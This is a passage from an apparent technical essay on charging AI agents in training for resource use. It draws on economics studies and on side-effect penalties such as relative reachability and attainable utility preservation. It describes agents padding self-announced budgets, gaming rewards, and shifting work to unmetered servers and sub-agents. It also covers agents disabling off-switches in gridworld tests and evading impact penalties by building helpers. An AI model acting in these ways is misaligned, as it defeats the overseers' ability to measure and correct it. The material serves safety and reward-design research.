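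No method kept the agents within every budget, so software still has to enforce any limit that must hold. In training, a team can let an agent overrun a token limit and score the attempt at zero, but it can let an agent break a limit on using a working credential only if the system behind that credential is simulated.

### Padded requests

Both prices and caps depend on information about needs, and Weitzman notes that producers have reason to distort it while the regulator is still deciding. Jensen's *Paying People to Lie* (2003) describes how this happens inside companies. A typical plan pays no bonus until a manager reaches about 80% of a target, then pays a rising bonus that reaches its maximum at about 120%. Managers can therefore earn more by negotiating a lower target. At one beverage company, a sales executive deliberately made a low demand forecast in order to beat it, and the region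 ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season.

Jensen relies mostly on cases like this one and knows of no good estimate of the total cost. One laboratory study that Jensen cites counted false reports. Among participants who had come close to a goal, 34.8% of reports were false when reaching the goal earned no money, and 48% were false when it did. Among participants in similar circumstances who had only been told to do their best, 14.8% of reports were false.

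Managers in companies understate expected sales and profits to get easier targets. When the target is a resource budget, overstating the need makes it easier to meet. An agent in training has no salary to protect, but it can also overstate its needs if it proposes its own budget and its reward depends on the proposal.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SelfBudgeter*, observed this in a math model that writes down a token budget before solving each problem. For a correct answer, the reward is highest when the length is (1 − α) times the announced budget, where α sets the tolerance. With α = 0.5, a 1,000-token solution scores 0.75 if the model announced 1,000 tokens, but 1 if it announced 2,000. A separate penalty applies only when the original model answered the question correctly and the budget exceeds the length of that answer, so the model can often pad its budget without penalty. Once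 the model had learned to match its budget to its answers, its budgets began to grow.

The model need not have intended to mislead. Attempts with padded budgets scored higher, so training made padding more likely. Li, Dong and colleagues reduced the padding by lowering α from 6 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, an accurate budget still scores only 0.75, so the formula continues to reward padding, but the best budget for a 1,000-token solution is about 1,110 tokens, only about 11% too high.

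Jensen's remedy is to make pay rise in a straight line with results, so that a given result earns the same bonus whatever the target was. The equivalent in training is to penalize the agent for what it uses and ignore what it asked for. This removes the incentive to game the request only if the request has no other effect. If the software treats the request as a limit, a larger request carries no penalty and will sometimes save an attempt that would otherwise run out of resources. The team then has to penalize the request as well, perhaps at a lower rate. Penalizing only the request would discourage padding, but the agent would have no reason to leave any of its allowance unused.

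### Allowances that expire

US federal agencies lose most of the money they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that the agencies' spending on contractors in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Use it or lose it* (2017), 16.5% of the spending fell in the last month, about twice what it would be if spending were even across the year.

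The late spending was also worse. In the 2013 version of Liebman and Mahoney's paper, year-end information technology projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than others to have a quality rating below the central value. One agency that could carry unused technology money into the next year had neither the rush nor the drop in quality. This is consistent with expiring budgets causing the rush, though a single agency may differ from the others in many ways. Using a model, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that letting agencies carry money over could raise the value of the spending by up to 13%.

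A token allowance that lapses at the end of an episode resembles an agency's budget in that anything left over is worthless. Training therefore reinforces spending that helps even slightly. The analogy is weaker for useless spending, which training does not reinforce but an official may still do to avoid appearing to have asked for too much. Lamb and colleagues' agents generally used more tokens and steps when the stated budget was larger, though their tool calls changed little. The extra spending was not necessarily wasted, because agents that spent more also tended to solve more tasks.

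Some reward functions encourage models to use tokens they don't need. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model to hit a token budget by penalizing answers that fall below it or exceed it, although it penalizes overruns more. The reward formula in *SelfBudgeter* also encourages padding. With α at 0.1 and an announced budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.5 at 1,500 tokens and 1 at 1,800, so adding 300 tokens of filler doubles the reward.

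In training, the equivalent of carrying money over is to credit the agent for each unit of its allowance it leaves unused. If every attempt in a group has the same allowance, the credit works like a penalty on each unit used. If the agent set its own allowance, the credit would reward it for asking for more than it needs and leaving the rest unused.

Budgets can also create incentives from one year to the next. Jensen describes managers who hold back a good result because it would raise next year's target. Ordinary training gives an agent no such reason, because no attempt earns more reward for keeping later limits generous. But an agent that drew on one account over many tasks, with a reward at the end, could learn to protect its future budgets.

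### The fine that increased lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers began fining parents 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

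| Late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centers | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they came late. The contract had not specified a penalty, so parents might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they would face, and abolishing it did not bring the old fear back. Another common reading is that the fine turned a favor from the teacher into a service parents could buy, which eased their guilt.

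In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated their day-care experiment in ten centers and again found that lateness increased after a fine was introduced, most of all among families who had often been late before. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described similar situations in an online survey, and respondents predicted less lateness for themselves when there was a fine. People may not behave as they predict in a survey, so this is weak evidence against the field results. It does suggest that the effect depends on the setting, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected a very large fine to reduce lateness.

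Adding a penalty for using a resource that was previously unpenalized in training lowers the score of attempts that use it, so the score alone gives no reason for use to rise. Use can rise, however, when a small penalty replaces a stricter rule. Suppose passes score 1 and failures score 0, a credential raises the agent's pass rate from 50% to 75%, and the team scores every attempt that uses the credential at zero. Attempts that don't use it average 0.5, so training discourages taking it. If the team switches to a penalty of 0.1, attempts that use the credential average 0.65, and training begins to reinforce taking it.

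A charge may also convey information, as the fine did. If the agent's instructions list a price for extra access, the model may read the price as permission for access it would otherwise have treated as off limits. The experiments on token and tool charges do not test this.

If an agent must never take something, failing without it should score higher than succeeding with it. Lamb and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, giving a reward of −1 to any attempt that went over budget, whether or not it solved the task. This generally produced the best compliance of the rewards they compared, but the agents solved fewer tasks within budget. On average, they fell 6.0 percentage points short of the best method, compared with 3.3 when overspending earned zero. Lamb and colleagues suspect the agents became too hesitant near the limit.

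Lateness stayed high after the fine ended because parents had learned something that removing the fine did not undo. Removing the charge on the credential would not undo the agent's habit either, and if training continued, taking the credential would earn 0.75 instead of 0.65. The team could go back to scoring such attempts at zero, but by then every attempt in a group might use the credential, leaving the agent no higher-scoring attempt to learn from.

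## Resources the cost meter does not count

When an agent has access to something like the unmetered server in the earlier examples, a higher penalty on metered resources may lead it to switch to unmetered ones without using less overall. This can happen even if the agent hides nothing and the server logs record every step, as long as the code that computes the reward doesn't use those logs.

### Ten units of help

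Suppose a task requires ten short computing jobs. The agent can run each job on a metered machine, which deducts c from its reward, or on a shared server that nobody meters. Reaching the server takes extra steps that sometimes fail, which reduces the reward by an average of k = 0.03 per job. Finishing the task earns a reward of 1. The table shows the policy that scores best at each value of c.

| Price per metered job (c) | Metered jobs | Unmetered jobs | Charge on the ledger | Average reward |
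|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 |

Once the price passes k, the agent moves all ten jobs to resources the meter does not count. The recorded cost drops from 0.20 to zero, but the agent still uses ten units. Doubling the price again changes nothing, because the agent can always get an unmetered unit for k.

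Ordinary training is enough to produce the switch, because raising the price from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the metered machine's score from 0.8 to 0.6, while the server scores 0.7 at any price.

In practice, the agent would probably switch to unmetered resources gradually, because some are easier to get than others. If the first job on the unmetered server takes effort equivalent to a penalty of 0.01, the second 0.02, and so on up to 0.10, the agent runs two jobs there when the penalty per metered job is 0.025, four at 0.045 and eight at 0.085. Metered use falls from eight jobs to six to two, and on the ledger this smooth decline looks just like learned restraint.

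A price can still discourage optional help, but only up to k. An agent will drop an eleventh job that adds 0.025 to its expected reward once the price exceeds 0.025. But a job that adds 0.05 is worth taking whatever the price, because the server provides it for 0.03.

The switch can also leave the team worse off. If a job costs the team $1 on the metered machine and $3 on the server, where it delays other people's work, moving ten jobs to the server raises the real cost from $10 to $30 while the recorded cost falls to zero.

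### Why a lower price can be better

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on students' test scores. This encourages the teacher to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

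If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured work in their model is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the employee's cost of effort, and is the amount of effort the employee takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth $10, an hour on other skills is worth $12, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour away from the others. The best bonus is then $10 − $12 × 0.5 = $4 an hour.

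The same reasoning corrects Pigou's rule, which sets a charge equal to the harm. If the agent takes s unmetered units for each metered unit it gives up, the best charge is

p = (harm per metered unit) − s × (harm per unmetered unit)

If an hour on the metered machine does 0.2 of harm, an hour on the server does 0.3, and s = 0.5, the charge should be 0.05. If s is 1, the formula gives −0.1, which would reward the agent for using the metered machine. A team would do better to charge nothing, since the agent could earn that reward by running the machine for no purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion for employees who can lower their measured performance without any loss to themselves.

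In their most extreme case, a homeowner hires a remodeling contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully it is done. The job is worthless without care, and any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's effort away from it, so the best contract pays a fixed fee. But this works only because the contractor in the model willingly does some work without a bonus. An AI agent may have no comparable restraint once the charge is removed.

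Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat constraints as a substitute for incentives, and recommend restricting employees' outside activities most where their main work is hardest to measure. For an agent, this means using permission limits to block access to resources the meter does not count. They further suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A training team could similarly penalize resource use heavily in environments where it counts every resource, and lightly elsewhere.

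Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking by AI agents grows with the number of tools they have. With ten tools, a team may have 55 things to check, because there are 45 pairs as well as the tools themselves. With twenty tools, the total rises to 210. If the team can run two checks per tool, it covers 36% of the total with ten tools but only 19% with twenty. This arithmetic assumes that every pair matters and needs a separate check. Resource use is often easier to cover, because a single billing record or network log can show what many tools consume.

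### Evidence from taxes and air pollution

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than other sources, such as their customers and credit card records, indicated. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the firms' tax returns before and after the notices. Only 11% to 19% of the firms filed a corrected return, depending on the tax year. When the notice stated the missing amount, firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents per missing dollar. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profit rose by only about $3,700 for every $100,000 of missing revenue.

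The notices concerned past years, so firms could change only their reports, not their business. Some of the added costs may have been genuine. But the most common addition was to "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify, and 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that honest mistakes are unlikely to explain the pattern. An agent that uses an uncounted server need not report anything false, but it poses the same accounting problem, because a check on one entry achieves little when another can offset it.

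In US air pollution monitoring, the gap is in time. Many sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The difference exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished after a period of clean air. There was no difference around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared where a monitor had been retired. Local governments were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days.

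This is weaker than the switch in the ten-unit example. Evidence from the retired monitors suggests that polluters had cut back on monitored days without moving the pollution to other days. Total pollution fell, but by less than 0.3%, because the 1.6% cut applied to only one day in six. A training team would create a similar gap if it charged for resources in only some episodes and the agent could tell which. For example, if a budget display appears only in the charged episodes, the agent can learn to economize only when it sees the display.

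### Where an agent's costs can move

Agents in training do use resources that the reward does not penalize them for using, even to the point of failing their task. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on chemistry questions. Under one version of the reward, which gave credit for necessary tool calls but did not penalize unnecessary ones, the model made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and half of them were repeats. In 97% of episodes it used up its calls without answering. Rewards that also penalized unnecessary calls brought the number to within 0.1 of what the questions required.

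A meter that counts only the main agent's tokens misses those used by sub-agents. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that can open a branch, do part of the task there and return a short summary to the main thread. When the main thread had filled more than half its allowed length, training penalized every token in it except those in turns that opened a branch. The table compares this agent with one that could also branch but was trained on results alone.

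| Test and training | Tokens in main thread | Branches | Tool calls | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, results only | 48,908 | 3.80 | 79.5 | 56.4% |
| Software repair, with penalties | 8,885 | 5.90 | 96.5 | 58.0% |
| Web research, results only | 22,285 | 3.88 | 16.0 | 56.7% |
| Web research, with penalties | 7,752 | 4.98 | 19.2 | 62.0% |

The main thread shrank by 82% on software repair, while branches and tool calls increased. Sun and colleagues wanted this result, because a short main thread helps the agent keep track of a long task. They also penalized failed tool calls and branches that strayed from their assignment, so the token penalty may not account for the whole change. But measuring only the main thread would have shown a large saving even though the agent was making more tool calls.

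*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) found that parallel sub-agents raised coding scores by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. If training doesn't penalize the agent for using sub-agents, outcome reward will reinforce using them even for such a small gain. Penalizing elapsed time doesn't solve this, because eight sub-agents that each work for five steps at the same time do 40 steps of work but add only five to the waiting time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) therefore tracks total work and total tokens alongside the longest chain of steps, and warns that redundant sub-agents can inflate the apparent speedup. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), agents given a crude bonus for parallel work may start sub-agents that do nothing useful.

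However, delegation is not always wasteful. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent that delegated used far fewer tokens on one set of long tasks than a single agent did, because each sub-agent had a shorter history to process. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) rewarded parallel reasoning with a small, capped bonus, limited all branches together to 40,000 tokens, and found no clear sign of redundant branches. These results favor penalizing total token use over penalizing the use of sub-agents itself.

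A meter that counts steps does not measure how much the agent does in each one. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents to operate computers under a limit on steps. The number of actions per step rose from about 1 to between 1.4 and 1.9, although the training was not designed to encourage this, and attempts became 33% to 45% shorter. If length here means steps, the midpoints of these ranges imply that agents took about as many actions per attempt as before. The agents mostly combined predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, so the change was probably harmless. But a limit on steps could also encourage a less careful agent to request a whole database at once instead of making ten requests for single records.

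An agent can save money by doing more in each turn, because it usually rereads its whole cached history every turn. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that sessions with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as others with a similar amount of text in the history. Combining independent calls in one turn reduces this rereading, which a charge on newly written tokens does not count.

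Files and credentials can outlast an episode, but the experiments above do not test this. Suppose one attempt saves its search results in a shared folder and later attempts read them without searching. Training will reinforce reading the saved results, even if it never rewards saving them. A charge of 0.2 for requesting a credential comes to 0.002 per task if the agent keeps the credential for 100 tasks. Charging for each hour that a credential remains valid would give the agent a reason to return it.

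Using other people's time can add less to the agent's cost meter than using any other resource. At the earlier made-up rate of 0.00005 per token, a 40-token message asking a colleague to run the tests adds 0.002, even if the colleague spends half an hour running them.

A charge can also make an agent skip work that nobody measures, as the bonus does with the teacher. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, address this by charging for missing evidence as well as for calls:

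u = (calls, with repeats counted twice)/B + (1 − share of the required evidence found)

B is an estimate, fixed before training, of how many calls the task needs. With B = 4, an agent that finds all the evidence in four calls has a cost of 1. An agent that stops after one call with a quarter of the evidence has a cost of 0.25 + 0.75, which is also 1, so it gains nothing by stopping early. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted toward making no calls, whereas models trained with CARE-PO at three sizes did not. However, an agent that already knows the answer and correctly makes no calls also has a cost of 1, which is a drawback for teaching restraint.

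### Graders that ignore unrequested changes

The outcome reward itself can miss side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct solutions to benchmark tasks, added a change nobody had asked for, and ran the benchmarks' own graders on the result. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, has a task in which the agent sends payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. Abrich's edited solution sent one coworker the same request twice and still passed.

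Abrich tested 48 AppWorld tasks built from 16 templates. Repeating the final action changed the stored data in five templates, and the grader missed the duplicate in two of those, which covered six tasks. The other benchmark, WorkArena, has agents fill in business forms in a web browser. When its grader checked only after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. When it checked after every entry, it caught extra fields filled in first, but still passed all eight runs that filled in an extra text or reference field last.

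Both graders were much better at detecting missing or wrong work. AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 such runs. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the other nine turned out to be correct. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but don't measure how common they are. Simple repairs worked on the tested runs. For AppWorld, a check on the number of new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted the correct solutions.

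Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the payment template, and their reward formulas would give full reward to a run that sends a duplicate request. Abrich, who did not train an agent, notes that such a reward neither encourages nor discourages duplicates. Adding a penalty for each call could encourage them. Suppose a payment request times out, and half of such requests have gone through. Checking first and resending only if necessary takes 1.5 calls on average, while resending immediately takes one. The penalty therefore favors resending immediately, which gives a coworker two requests half the time. A general penalty on side effects, the subject of the next section, could count the duplicate without a separate rule for each task.

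### Auditing the meter

An audit starts by listing everything the agent can use up, keep or cause someone else to spend. For each resource, the team notes what the reward counts and which independent record would show what the reward leaves out.

| Resource | What a narrow meter counts | Where the rest appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Tokens in the main thread | Usage records for the whole episode |
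| Tool calls | Number of calls or steps | Actions taken and data returned |
| Cached text | Newly written tokens | Cache reads on the bill |
| Processor time, which ROME used for mining | Tokens and tool calls | Process logs on each machine |
| Stored files | Files created through one tool | Disk contents before and after the episode |
| Credentials | New requests | Credentials still valid afterward |
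| People's time | Nothing | Messages, support tickets and approval requests |

The team then compares the reward ledger with these records, episode by episode. If the ledger shows 2,000 tokens and the bill shows 30,000, the missing 28,000 may come from sub-agents or cached text. The records should come from systems the agent can't edit. The comparison should cover all episodes or a random sample, since a predictable schedule invites the behavior Zou found. Catching an agent that falsifies records requires further tests.

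Before relying on the records, the team can test them by planting known leaks, much as Abrich did with the graders. The team adds an unneeded sub-agent, file or credential to a successful attempt, then checks whether the addition appears in the records and lowers the score. If it appears in the records but doesn't change the score, it is an unmetered resource. If it neither appears in the records nor lowers the score, the inventory needs a better record.

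The last test is to raise the penalty on one resource and measure use of the others. Starting from the same model, the team trains one copy with the old penalty and another with double that penalty. Suppose that, per 1,000 episodes, the higher penalty cuts metered machine time from 100 hours to 60, while use of the shared server grows from 10 hours to 40. The meter records a drop of 40 hours, but total use falls by only 10. Each metered hour saved adds 0.75 hours on the server, so s is 0.75. If an hour does 0.2 of harm on either machine, the best penalty per metered hour is 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05.

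The team should repeat both runs from several random starting points, because training runs with the same reward can produce very different results, as Lee and colleagues' runs did. It should also compare success rates, since total use can fall because the agent gives up more often. If use of other resources doesn't rise, the agent may not have found the unmetered route yet. Adding a few scripted attempts that use the route shows whether the reward would favor it once the agent found it.

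## Penalizing side effects without listing them

An audit starts from a list of resources, so it misses whatever the team forgot to include. An impact penalty is meant to work without a list, by lowering the reward according to how much the agent has changed its surroundings in any way. Ideally it would cover a duplicate payment request, a credential that lasts beyond the episode and a server left running, even if nobody had thought of them in advance. Researchers developed the best-known versions between 2018 and 2020 and tested them in small simulated worlds.

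### What to compare, and how

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the problem into two choices. The baseline is the state of the world against which the penalty measures change. The deviation measure turns the difference between the baseline and the actual state into a number, d. At each step the agent receives

R = r − β·d

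where r is the reward for the task and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one agent can save a few seconds by walking through a vase, while another has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible. With a suitable β, the penalty exceeds the small reward for saving time but not the large reward for the omelette. Like a charge, the penalty therefore separates necessary changes from unnecessary ones only by how much reward they add.

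Three baselines are common. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the episode began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing all episode. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A box blocked the way, and pushing it in any direction was irreversible because the agent ended up on the other side. The agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck.

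### Three measures of impact

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off. If reaching state s from state x takes n steps, the reachability R(x, s) is γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. It is 0 if s is out of reach. The measure is

d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it carries a larger penalty than pushing the box to the side. With this measure, the agent took the slightly longer, safer path.

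Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which looks at what the agent could achieve. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never actually pursues. For each goal i, V_i(x) is the most reward the agent could collect from state x onward if it pursued that goal. In its simplest form, the measure is

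d = average over goals i of |V_i(current) − V_i(baseline)|

The auxiliary goals can be random, because an action that changes an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to change its ability to achieve others. Spilling paint in a factory, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

AUP penalizes increases in an agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals as well as decreases, because Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the operators are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will be unable to pursue any of its auxiliary goals, but if it hides, it can still pursue all of them. Hiding therefore greatly increases its ability compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on decreases alone would not apply.

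By the same reasoning, AUP penalizes gaining power more directly than these other penalties do. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, acquiring money, compute or access should raise many of the V_i at once, even when nobody chose the goals with those resources in mind.

A third method, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gives the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could do some other task next. If future task i would take n steps from the current state, and n′ steps had the agent done nothing, the bonus in a world without chance events is

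β × average over tasks i of γ^max(n, n′)

The agent gets the full bonus as long as it makes no future task harder. Making a task easier earns nothing extra, so in such a world the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### A key the agent does not need

Suppose someone offers a coding agent a key to another server. There are three states: the offer is open, the agent has the key, or the offer has lapsed. If the agent does nothing, the offer lapses for good. If the agent takes the key, it can return the key in one step, which has the same result as letting the offer lapse. Each auxiliary goal is to reach one of the three states, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

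| Auxiliary goal | Value after taking the key | Value after doing nothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the key | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Have neither key nor offer | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Have the offer open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AUP adds the changes regardless of sign, so the penalty for taking the key is 1.1/3, or about 0.37, at β = 1. Relative reachability counts only the decrease, so its penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. The future-task bonus drops by the same 0.03. Without its baseline, the future-task method would encourage taking the key, because the bonus would be 0.63 with the key and 0.33 without it.

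If the key does nothing for the task, each of these penalties discourages taking it, though two barely do. If the key raises the expected reward by 0.25, as the second machine did, only AUP still discourages taking it. At half strength, the AUP penalty is 0.18, which is less than the benefit, so training would reinforce taking the key. With AUP, the team doesn't need to list resources, but it still has to choose a penalty larger than the benefit.

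The result also depends on the offer lapsing. Suppose the key stays on a hook, and the agent can take it or put it back at any time. Having the key is then worth 0.9 after doing nothing and 1 after taking it, so the penalty drops from 0.37 to about 0.07. An agent that can take the key at any time already has most of the power the key gives, as AUP measures it. This is a serious weakness on a computer where the agent can read files containing working passwords.

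### Undoing, interfering and standing still

Each baseline gives the agent a reason to behave badly. In one gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation for the rest of the episode. With the usual form of relative reachability, the agent learned to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

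The stepwise baseline fixes this by counting each change only once, when the agent makes it. But by itself it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks several steps later, and by then the baseline contains a broken vase too. Designers can catch these effects by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current state and from the baseline state, and comparing the two futures.

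In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues found a gap in that remedy. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The simulation correctly attributes the broken vase to opening the door. But the agent incurs that penalty whether or not it closes the door afterward, so it has no reason to close it. The researchers therefore recommended a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the same type that had led the other agent to put its vase back.

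This choice is easier when a checker rewards only the final state. The agent with the vase could undo its work because it had already collected the reward, whereas a coding agent that undoes its repair fails the task. The coding agent might still undo benefits that the checker ignores, but the inaction baseline is less of a problem than in the gridworld.

A starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In another gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a belt toward a customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so agents using relative reachability or AUP with this baseline removed the dish from the belt. With either inaction baseline they left it alone, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. On a shared code repository, a penalty based on the starting state could encourage an agent to block its colleagues' edits.

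A drawback of inaction baselines is that an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. In 2019, Turner and colleagues scaled the AUP penalty so that losing all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals carried a penalty of λ. Reaching the goal square ended the episode and removed all those abilities, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does useful work.

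Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing doesn't help when doing nothing is dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a driver who judges that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent driving on a winding road would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because if it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but nobody has a general rule for choosing such defaults.

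AUP can also discourage useful work. Repairing a broken test system makes many other goals easier for the agent to achieve, so AUP penalizes the repair just as it penalizes taking a key.

### Getting a helper to do it

AUP measures what the agent itself could do. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent could escape the penalty by building a helper.

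In Armstrong's example, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could itself reach a red button. The robot assembles a second robot from parts, programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever serves the first robot's goal, and attaches the second robot's legs last. Throughout, the first robot could still have walked to the red button as quickly as before, so the penalty stays at zero. The first robot then does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot acts without restriction.

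Simulating the future with the agent doing nothing only partly closes this loophole. The agent now incurs a penalty if its helper presses the red button, but the helper can stand right beside the button, where the agent itself could not have gone without a penalty. Armstrong describes this as a change from "do not have the power to do it" to "do not do it." A helper could hold a great deal of power as long as it did not use that power in ways that affect the auxiliary goals.

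Penalties on losing abilities are harder to evade this way, because an agent that gives its own legs to a helper becomes less able to reach the red button. Armstrong concludes that building a helper lets an agent largely evade AUP's limit on power, but that relative reachability still works under the inaction baseline. However, relative reachability does little to discourage acquisition, even when there is no helper.

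An obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own. AUP already does this when the agent can give the helper orders. If the helper acts independently, someone has to decide what counts as a helper, and Armstrong points out that even a boulder rolling in the right direction could serve as one. Another proposed fix is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, so that a helper cannot make the agent better at the task without raising the measured ability. But doing nothing still incurs no penalty, and with careful timing the agent could build the helper without changing that measurement.

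The gridworld tests gave agents nothing to build a helper from, so they do not show whether agents would learn to build one in training. A language-model agent may have easier ways to get help, such as starting a sub-agent or scheduling a program to run later. A training team can trace much of this through process records and count the helpers' abilities as the agent's own. The records would not show whether the agent had persuaded a person to act for it.

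### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared several penalties on five gridworld tests. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing a rescue, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Penalty | Tests passed | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline with planning | 5 | None |
| AUP, stepwise baseline without planning | 4 | Off-switch |
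| AUP, inaction baseline | 4 | Undoing a rescue |
| AUP, decreases only | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 | Off-switch, undoing a rescue |
| None | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |

The off-switch test is the most relevant to persistence, and two of the failures confirm that a penalty on decreases alone does not discourage resisting shutdown. The agent without planning failed instead because it compared acting now with waiting one step, and after waiting it could still have disabled the switch. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point per step for staying on, with γ = 0.996, that comparison gives a change of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The planning agents could simulate nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, which no agent on a real computer has.

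The future-task method also became less reliable when Krakovna and colleagues replaced exact calculation with a neural network. In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent without the bonus left both stuck. The exact method left none stuck, and the network left an average of 0.53 per episode. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, while the network reduced the number of stuck boxes from 3 to 1.04.

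Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife benchmark is much larger. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns rewards for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. There are often fragile green patterns nearby, which don't affect the reward. At the end, the benchmark compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley used this comparison only for testing, since an agent trained on it could learn to protect green cells and nothing else.

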